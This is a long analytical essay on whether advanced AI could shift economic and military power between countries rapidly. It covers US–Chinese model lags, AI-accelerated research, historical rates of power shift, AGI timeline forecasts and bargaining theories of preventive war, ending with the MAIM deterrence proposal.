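| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
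| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026, broadly unchanged since | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month figure corresponds to an average gap of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes seven months. Either the best models improved unusually fast in 2026 or the two methods count months differently, so the table does not prove that the lag has shrunk by almost half.

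A country's AI models can score far below the leaders on hacking tests while being only a few months behind. In July 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's successor came out in October and performed about as well on three new tests as an American model from June, although neither could complete the hardest test.

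Forecasts for the coming months are less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that China could fall up to nine months behind, which would still be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

### Chips and borrowed models

Davidson considered diffusion the best objection to his own argument that one country could outgrow the rest, and the narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports the objection. The gap is narrow even though the United States has far more computing power. The White House figure put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 74 per cent, and a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues put China's at about 15 per cent. Both figures are based on data that cover only a small part of the world's total. Huxiu cites an estimate that one American laboratory has over 36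 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

Chinese AI companies have stayed close to American ones partly by using their chips more efficiently. American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American models. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) do not think distillation alone explains why the gap is small.

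How long levelling lasts depends partly on the source of China's progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar channels. They use this division to study what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, but it also helps to show what would happen if those companies sped up and sold less. A rival could then keep improving its homegrown part, but it could not distil models it had no access to.

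The effect of American controls on chip exports is hard to isolate. The controls were in place both while Chinese models were catching up in the first half of 2026 and while they were falling behind in the autumn. The autumn reversal happened at about the same time as a crackdown on distillation and a burst of American model releases.

Their effect on the number of chips is probably more important than their effect on the best model. If China and the United States had equally good AI workers, but the United States had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many workers. The two countries' economies and weapons laboratories would then gain at very different rates, even though their models were equally good. China has other strengths, including its lead in industrial robots, which would matter more once AI could do physical work.

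Technology also flows from China to the United States. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found American companies large and small adopting Chinese downloadable models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

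A country's businesses can benefit from AI even if the country doesn't make the best models. Firms in Brazil or Germany can download the same model files as Airbnb. The cost advantage of Chinese models may be fading, though. In the December figures, an American model that scored 57 cost $1.01 per task, while a Chinese one that scored 42 cost $5.08.

### If AI speeds up research and adoption

The effects of earlier technological revolutions were delayed and evened out across countries, but their machines did not do research. There is now direct evidence that AI does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

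According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

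Anthropic's contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. According to an article in Huxiu, Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 per cent.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of improving AI, less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Epoch AI found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it may not extend to the broader abilities that most of the economy pays for.

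#### What happens to delay

Faster research shortens only part of the delay. Suppose a new industrial process takes three years to develop and 20 years to spread. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 23 years to a little over 20.

The delay would shrink much more if AI helped with adoption too. Half of those 20 years might go on planning, training and writing software, and the other half on construction, permits and replacing old equipment. If AI made the first half ten times faster as well, the whole process would take a little over 11 years. It would fall to about two years only if AI also made the second half ten times faster, which would require capable robots and governments willing to grant approvals quickly.

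Software companies have probably adopted AI so fast because they need little new physical equipment to use it. Hacking and intelligence analysis could follow, because governments already have the computers, but shipbuilding and power generation would take longer.

#### What happens to levelling

Power could keep levelling out between countries even as AI progress accelerated, if rivals got the same help from AI a few months later. They would stay the same number of months behind, although each month would bring more progress. Chinese companies can already run open models that are about as good at hacking as the best American models of June 2026, so they may get much of the benefit that American researchers were getting that summer.

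Countries need chips to run AI models, including models developed elsewhere. If AI doubled the pace of research in the United States but raised it by only half in China, China would fall another three months behind each year. AI would stop narrowing the gap between countries sooner if the leading companies stopped selling their best models and used them only for their own research.

### How to tell that a brake is failing

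The best indicator of whether the shift is being delayed is growth in adjusted total factor productivity, preferably measured outside the industries that build AI. GDP is less useful because data-centre building alone raises it. To increase its share of world output by one percentage point a year, the United States would need to grow by about 7 per cent a year. That is roughly five points more than usual, and productivity growth of 0.07 per cent is far too low to supply it. Productivity growth of 4 or 5 per cent for two years running would mean that the shift was no longer being delayed.

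The best indicator of levelling is the lag in months on tests that stay the same from one reading to the next. AISI's hacking estimates come closest to this. A lag that grew from 4–7 months to more than a year would be a clear warning, especially if America's share of computing power was also rising. One bad month for Chinese companies is not enough evidence, because a single new release can reverse it.

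Both indicators could be late. Productivity statistics are published after the event and often revised. The tests have problems too, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The companies' own safety thresholds might provide an earlier signal. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A rival government would also want to know how long American companies use their best models internally before releasing them, since comparing public models would miss a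 lead in unreleased ones.

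## Historical and projected rates side by side

If neither delay nor levelling occurs, advanced AI could shift power between countries much faster than any peacetime rise has. The historical GDP rates in the table come from Maddison's estimates. The projected rates are for a country whose share of world output rises from 25 to 50 per cent while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Case | Share of world GDP, points a year | Multiple of the typical rise | Share of world warship tonnage, points a year |
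|---|---|---|---|
| **Happened** | | | |
| Typical peacetime rise | 0.21 | 1 | About 0.25 (Germany before 1914, China since 2000) |
| Fastest peacetime rise | 0.56 (China, 1990–2003) | 2.7 | 2.6 (United States, 1945–49) |
| Soviet collapse, 1989–92 | −1.4 | 6.7 | No figure |
| American wartime boom | About 3 (1940–44) | 14 | About 6 (1940–45) |
| **Projected** | | | |
| Modest effect (4% growth) | 0.2 | 1 | No projection |
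| 30% growth | 5.3 | 25 | No projection |
| Output doubles every year | 15 | About 70 | No projection |

The typical rate is the median for Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and China during their rises, so it is typical only of countries that rose a lot. The wartime GDP figure is rough because Maddison gives no world totals for those years. On his figures, American output was a fifth of the world total in 1940 and grew by about 84 per cent by 1944. If output elsewhere stayed flat, the American share rose by about 12 points. The United States had lost roughly half of that gain by 1950.

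With 30 per cent growth, the leader would gain share nine times as fast as China did in its best years, but less than twice as fast as the United States did during the war. With yearly doubling, it would gain share 27 times as fast as China did and five times as fast as the United States did. In the modest case, the shift might not look unusual to historians.

These ratios do not depend much on how output is priced. If the leader started from 15 per cent, roughly the American share at purchasing power parity, which Maddison uses, the two fast cases would average 4.7 and 13 points a year.

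The length of the period matters more. According to MacroScan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union produced 12.8 per cent of world output in 1973 and 5.4 per cent in 1998. Their share fell by only 0.3 percentage points a year on average, because the average spreads a sudden collapse over 25 years. The fast projections cover less than five years, so the three-year Soviet figure is a fairer comparison for them than a rise that took decades.

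Comparing two rivals directly removes the need for a world total. In Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Germany's economy was about the same size as France's in 1870 and 64 per cent larger in 1913. A country growing by 30 per cent a year against a rival's 3 per cent would open the same gap in a little over two years. If its output doubled every year, opening that gap would take nine months.

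Tonnage has its own column because a percentage point of world warship tonnage isn't comparable to a percentage point of world GDP. The tonnage figures come from two different counts of warships, so ratios between them are approximate. Even so, the American navy's share of tonnage grew more than 20 times as fast in wartime as the German and Chinese shares did in peacetime, whereas the American share of GDP grew only 14 times as fast as in a typical rise. The GDP column may therefore understate how fast AI could shift military power.

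### What each projection assumes

The historical rates are uncertain only because the measurements are poor, while the projected rates follow exactly from chosen assumptions. Nobody has observed an economy the size of America's growing by 30 per cent a year, and the table could just as easily include a rate of 200 per cent.

The modest case assumes that AI adds only about a percentage point to the leader's growth, and that other countries go without this extra growth for more than a century. The second assumption is much more demanding than the first.

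The case with 30 per cent growth depends on at least five conditions. The probabilities below are invented. Each one covers the next ten years and assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Invented probability | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all work, including physical work | 60% | 60% |
| The leader's economy grows by 30% a year despite regulation and shortages of energy and land | 50% | 30% |
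| One country gets there well before the others | 70% | 21% |
| Growth elsewhere stays near 3% for almost five years | 30% | 6% |
| Nobody stops the leader by force or sabotage | 80% | 5% |

Four of the five conditions each have a probability of at least 50 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is only 5 per cent. This result is very sensitive to the inputs, as adding ten percentage points to each probability raises it to 12 per cent.

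Yearly doubling has the same conditions, except that factories and robots must be able to double within a year and the other countries need to fall behind for only 20 months. If this cuts the probability of the growth condition to 25 per cent but raises the probability of slow growth elsewhere to 50 per cent, the probabilities of all the conditions multiply to 4 per cent. Yearly doubling is then only slightly less likely than the less extreme case.

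AI could give a country a sudden military advantage without an economic boom, but it would have to speed up weapons research greatly. The leader would also have to field the results before its rivals could copy or counter them and, against a nuclear power, prevent nearly all retaliation. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* add further conditions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe that scenario as one of many possible futures. They have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were later.

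Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead. Anyone can make a scenario look absurd by splitting it into 20 conditions and giving each a probability of 80 per cent, for an overall probability of about 1 per cent. A condition can also fail without stopping the shift. If diffusion lifts growth elsewhere to 20 per cent while the leader grows by 30 per cent, the fourth condition fails, but the leader still gains 1.8 points a year, three times China's fastest rate.

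The conditions also affect one another. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. So the sooner such AI arrives, the harder it may be to keep other countries from getting it.

Published estimates of the growth condition differ widely. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson in 2021 gave a 30 per cent chance of growth above 30 per cent a year this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. In the rapid-progress scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist gave only a 10 per cent chance that American growth would exceed 7 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The median AI expert in the same survey gave the same chance to growth above 9.3 per cent. Both forecasts imply that 30 per cent growth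 would be very unlikely even with the AI it requires.

### When the AI might arrive

The condition people most often try to forecast is the arrival of the AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All six forecasters also think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

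The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) seems to put AGI more than 20 years later. The median expert chose 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) chose 2047.

These figures cannot be compared directly, because they answer different questions:

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
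|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Ability | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Better than 90% of professionals at nine-tenths of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job |
| Price and availability | No requirement | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | No panel | More than half the panel must agree that AGI exists |
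| What the forecast assumes | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 |
| Form of answer | Probability before a date | Median year |

The AI Futures Project's milestone requires more ability than the panel's, but an unreleased model could meet it. The same model would not meet the panel's milestone until somebody sold it at a reasonable price and most of the panel accepted that it was AGI, which could take years.

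The panel's dates are also later than they look. The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying this by the 50 per cent chance attached to 2050 gives about a 40 per cent chance by that year, and the chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The same rough calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039, so the panel does not rule out an early date.

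Small differences in wording can move such forecasts by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds similar. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the answers about tasks far more widely than those about occupations.

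The AI Futures Project's forecast also changed suddenly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely moved. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, from which the forecasters infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent. A result this unlikely justifies a large revision if the estimate is right, but METR would not be surprised if the true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one. If the true pace is near the bottom of that range, the forecast would lose much of its support.

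Past forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent.

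Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

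This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to expect faster economic growth, because most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Neither group's milestone requires robots, so either could be reached on time with the first condition for 30 per cent growth only partly met.

### Which past to compare it with

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely something is. Choosing one for AI is difficult because experts disagree about what sort of event it is. On average, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24 per cent to agriculture, and 11 per cent to the rise of humans.

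Great-power shifts since 1816 are the most direct comparison for the projections because both are changes in the same quantity. Judging by those shifts, a country might gain a fifth of a percentage point of world GDP a year, or about three points in a world war. No decade in that period contains a sustained shift of five points a year. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). For 21 decades without such a shift, that gives a chance of about 4 per cent in the next decade.

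The rule treats the decades as independent and alike, which they weren't. More importantly, people did nearly all the work in all of them. If AI removes the limit set by human labor, the record shows only how fast power shifted under that limit. But someone who thinks AI will be like electricity should stay close to the historical rates, since electricity spread during this period without making power shift faster.

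Technological monopolies, such as the American lead in nuclear weapons, suggest that a country can gain an important ability almost overnight and lose its exclusive hold on it within a few years (only 20 months in Bostrom's median case). They also suggest that a monopoly may bring less political influence than its owner expects. But most of these technologies had a single purpose, so they are better evidence of how long a lead lasts than of what a country could do with it.

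The third possible class is changes in the world's growth rate. The Council of Economic Advisers and Forethought take the Industrial Revolution as a model, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as industrialisation did. On their account, growth accelerated for much of history because higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. This stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restart the loop, and the steady growth of the past century would then be a poor guide to future growth.

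This class has very few cases, perhaps only farming and industry, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable doubts about the older data. Faster growth also doesn't necessarily shift power much. According to Wikipedia's *List of countries by largest historical GDP*, Britain's share of world output fell from 9.1 per cent in 1870 to 8.3 per cent in 1913, as other countries industrialised.

If the United States repeated Britain's rise from 1820 to 1870 ten times faster, its share would rise from 25 to about 38 per cent in five years, or 2.6 points a year. That is nearly five times China's best rate, but half the rate in the 30 per cent case.

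A forecaster can also take the growth rate from one class and the length of the lead from another. If the United States grew by 30 per cent a year, and the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year for 20 months before matching the American rate, the American share would level off at about 33 per cent. That gain of eight percentage points would be slightly larger than China's between 1990 and 2003.

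## Theories in which rapid shifts cause preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on a declining power's fear of a rising one, but fear alone doesn't explain why the speed of the rise should matter.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational governments would fight when both know that war will destroy things they could have shared. Suppose Avaria and Belmark are disputing 100 units of income. A war would destroy 20 of them, and Avaria has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, while Belmark has a 30 per cent chance. By fighting, Avaria can expect 56 units and Belmark 24. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave Avaria between 56 and 76. The width of this range equals the 20 units the war would destroy, so such a range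 exists whenever war would destroy something.

Some familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight when there is a deal they would both prefer. Without a world government, nobody stops states from fighting, but they could still make such a deal. The usual account of preventive war doesn't explain why they fail to make one either. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer the declining state enough to keep the peace.

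Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and can gain by bluffing. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but one state would later have a reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. He puts preventive war in the second group. In his account, the declining state attacks because its rival cannot commit to not using its future strength, and the rival's growing strength would not be enough by itself to cause the attack.

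### Powell's condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that scholars had relied too heavily on bluffing and ignorance to explain war. In most of their models, states that knew everything about each other would never fight, so a war ought to end once each side has learned from the fighting what the other can do. But 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Britain's conduct in the 1930s also fits these models badly, because Britain became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as it learned more about his aims.

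Powell therefore looked for a reason that states might fight even with full information. In a simple case of his model, two states divide 100 units of income in every round, for ever. If they fight in any round, the winner takes all the income from then on, less the share that the war destroyed. Suppose again that war destroys 20 per cent of the income and that Belmark has a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first round. This time, its chance rises to 70 per cent in the second round and stays there.

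From the second round on, Belmark can expect 56 units a round by fighting. It will not accept less, so Avaria can get at most 44. In the first round, Avaria can still start a war that gives it an expected 56 units in every round. Belmark can offer it all 100 units in the first round and promise it 60 in every later one, but Avaria cannot rely on the promise, because both sides know that Belmark will be strong enough to break it. If Avaria cares enough about the future, it attacks, because 100 units in the first round do not make up for getting at least 12 fewer in every later round than it would expect from war.

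The general condition takes a few more steps. Let B be the value today of all the income there is to divide, now and later. Let R₁ and R₂ be what the rising state can secure by fighting in the first and second rounds, and F₁ what the falling state can secure by fighting in the first. A payoff that comes one round later counts for only δ times as much, where δ is a little below one. Since the rising state will insist on at least R₂ in the second round, the most it can credibly leave for the other state is B − δR₂. The falling state fights if F₁ is larger than this. Rearranging, and subtracting R₁ from both sides, gives

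δR₂ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + F₁)

The left side measures how far power shifts in one round, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

If war destroys a fraction d of the income, R₁ and F₁ add up to (1 − d)B whichever state is stronger, so the right side equals dB. If the rising state's chance of winning increases by D and both states are patient, which means that δ is close to one, the left side is close to D(1 − d)B. Dividing by B leaves

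D(1 − d) > d, which is the same as D > d / (1 − d)

In the example, D is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side of the first form is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. The left side is larger, so Avaria attacks.

| Share of the income that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning needed for war |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
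| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

The last row follows because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

D is a change in a state's chance of victory, not in its share of power. When Belmark's share rose from 40 to 60 per cent in the earlier example, its chance of winning a conventional war might have risen from 30 to 70 per cent, since the stronger side usually wins. Between two states with secure nuclear weapons, D might be close to zero for the same gain in share.

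Powell shows that two other causes of war have the same structure. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a power shift of 2f, and war follows if 2f(1 − d) > d. A cyberweapon that could blind an enemy for a day might therefore cause a war even if the long-run balance of power was steady.

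The other cause is a dispute over a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives it up is weaker in the next negotiation as well as the current one. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could be a similar case.

He also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring an attack means paying for armed forces year after year, and a state may decide that trying to eliminate the threat would cost less in the end. A permanent AI arms race could cause a war in this way, however slowly power shifted.

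### What counts as fast

If Belmark's 40-point gain takes ten rounds instead of one, its chance of winning rises by only four points a round. That is far below the 25 points that Powell's condition requires for war when fighting destroys 20 per cent, so no single round's gain causes a preventive war.

But the model measures time in bargaining rounds, not years. A round lasts as long as it takes one government to make an offer, the other to answer it, and both to put the result into effect. If governments could strike a new bargain every month, a ten-month shift would span ten rounds. If a serious treaty takes three years, as it did for Avaria and Belmark, a two-year shift is over within a single round. The shifts in the fastest AI scenarios could therefore be sudden in the theory's sense, unless diplomacy speeds up too.

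A slower shift, in four-point steps, can also cause war if the declining state is patient enough to give weight to their combined effect. Suppose each round lasts a year. Avaria can see that in ten years Belmark will be able to insist on 56 units a year. Belmark can credibly offer at most all 100 units a year for the first ten years and 44 a year after that. If Avaria values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, this offer is worth the same to it as a steady 66 units a year, more than the 56 it could expect from a war. If it discounts each year by only 1 per cent, the offer is worth 49, so it prefers war.

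| Time the 40-point shift takes | Peace breaks down if Avaria discounts each year by less than |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% |
| 10 years | 2.4% |
| 40 years | 0.6% |

So even a 40-year shift could cause a war, but only if the declining government cared about its successors' income nearly as much as its own, and few governments that face an election every four years do. When the shift takes one year, almost any government cares enough about future income to fight.

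The political scientist Colin Krainin reached a similar conclusion in 2017, showing that slow shifts can also lead to preventive war if they last long enough. In these theories, faster shifts still make this kind of war more likely.

### Why fight, and why not slow down?

Bahar Leventoğlu and Branislav Slantchev objected in 2007 that a large, rapid shift is not sufficient for war, because the theory also has to explain how fighting would solve the problem. Powell assumed that it would, by modeling a single war as settling the dispute permanently. In reality the loser may recover, as the defeated countries in Organski and Kugler's study did within 15 to 20 years, in which case the attacker has fought a war and only delayed the shift.

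An attack on an AI programme could cause a much shorter delay. Missiles can destroy a data centre, but copies of the software elsewhere and the people who know how to write it may survive. An attack that delays a rival by one year is worthwhile only if that year is very valuable or the attacker is prepared to strike again.

In 2011, Thomas Chadefaux asked why a rising state does not prevent war by agreeing to limit its strength. States have demilitarised borders and given up weapons programmes for this purpose. Belmark could prevent the war in the first example by limiting its gain to 25 points, so that its chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent. It could then insist on 44 units a round in future, more than the 24 it could expect if Avaria attacked now. In Chadefaux's model, shifts cause war only when bargaining over the sources of power is impossible or too costly.

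Monitoring AI may well require states to reveal too many secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, so a state could easily hide military uses behind civilian ones, and inspections thorough enough to catch this would expose the inspected state's industrial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might let Avaria identify which of Belmark's weapons used AI, but it would not limit the civilian research that might produce most of Belmark's future strength.

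The American nuclear monopoly is consistent with Powell's condition, because American leaders expected a war to be very damaging and the monopoly to last longer than it did. But it is weak support, because moral and political objections would also explain why the United States did not attack.

### The limits of nuclear deterrence in the model

The first table assumes that war would be just as destructive later as it is now. Under that assumption, its last row seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, however fast the balance shifts, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what most disputes are about. The assumption would no longer hold if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that state could win without suffering retaliation.

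Suppose a nuclear war today would destroy 90 of the 100 units and each side has an even chance of winning. Avaria can then expect five units from fighting. If Belmark will later be certain to win without losses, it will be able to demand all 100 units. Avaria can expect more from fighting now than from waiting, so in the model it starts the war.

The model is unreliable when taken this far, because it treats the survivors of a nuclear war as owning a small share of a prize, when they might also have lost cities that were never part of the dispute. A government that counted those cities would probably give in. The example still shows why nuclear deterrence could fail just before an expected breakthrough. Peace between nuclear powers depends on each side's belief that its weapons will still work later, and a government could lose that belief even if Fearon is right that AI will not make nuclear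 arsenals vulnerable.

### Would anyone attack an AI project?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war over AGI. They found the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

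Their framework has four variables: (1) the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, (2) how well an attack would work, (3) what their state would lose by attacking, and (4) whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes these from a later version. The first and third correspond to D and d in Powell's condition. The second is the question that Leventoğlu and Slantchev study. Powell's model assumes the fourth, because its rising state always takes as much as it can get.

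The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Delay and levelling, the two things that could limit an AI-driven shift, would therefore also reduce the risk of war.

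The finding about monopolies is surprising, since the state with the monopoly is already ahead. But unlike a state that is behind, it would no longer have to guess what AGI can do, and it might be able to use AGI to make its attack cheaper and more effective. On the other hand, it would have to keep attacking as one country after another approached AGI, and the United States did not attack other countries to protect its nuclear monopoly.

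*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival from taking the lead. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it. They may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is also hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

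They think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry about Taiwan, where an AI race would raise the stakes of a crisis that could happen anyway. Taiwan seems the more likely route to war, because each government would only have to take a slightly greater risk over an island it already cared about, rather than decide to bomb a laboratory.

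#### Beliefs can shift faster than power

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a reason to consider using force and deterrence then fails, so that they decide force is a good idea. He thinks people who write about AI concentrate on the first condition and neglect the second. States often fear and dislike one another, but wars between them are rare.

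If leaders' beliefs matter more than real progress, as Mueller argues, measured rates of shift could fail to show the danger. Real military power takes months or years to change, but a government's beliefs can change in an afternoon. If a president's advisers revised their forecasts as sharply as the AI Futures Project did in November, the D in Powell's condition could jump from five points to 50 between two meetings without any change in military power.

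Beliefs could also make war less likely. Mueller notes that China may not want to stop American progress if it expects to copy the technology and put it to better use. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, assumes that Chinese spies will follow American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to stop them. China's fears should then roughly match the real danger. But IAPS adds that doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in America. If the doubters are wrong, China might recognise the shift only when it was nearly over.

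Mueller advises a government that is ahead against exaggerating what AGI will do, at least while its rival is nervous. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to investors and get more attention than the government does.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps prefers a quick, visible race to AGI, whereas Powell's theory implies that rapid shifts in power can cause preventive war. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst. She writes that such uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

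AI should make the problem worse at first, because outsiders cannot inspect a rival's code the way they can count its missiles. But Kreps expects AGI to help as a forecasting tool that could predict how a blockade might escalate or how an opponent would interpret a troop movement. Governments could keep separate systems and still agree on common ways to test them, so that rivals would start from similar predictions.

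Her argument addresses Fearon's first explanation of war, in which states misjudge each other, but not his second. Powell's two states have perfect information, and they fight because of what they know. If Avaria's forecasting system correctly predicted that Belmark would be dominant in a year, Avaria would have more reason to attack. Britain went to war in 1939 after learning more about its opponent.

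Which of them is right about AI depends on what Avaria would learn from better information. If it learned that the coming shift was small, or that Belmark's new weapons could not disable its own, Kreps would be right, and a faster, clearer race would ease tensions. If it learned that the shift would be larger than the surplus from peace, it would lose its last reason to delay an attack. Better information may also be hard to get, because the state with the most alarming lead would have the strongest reason to hide that lead.

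### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to deter states from making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. This form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that made such a bid should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means such as hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centres.

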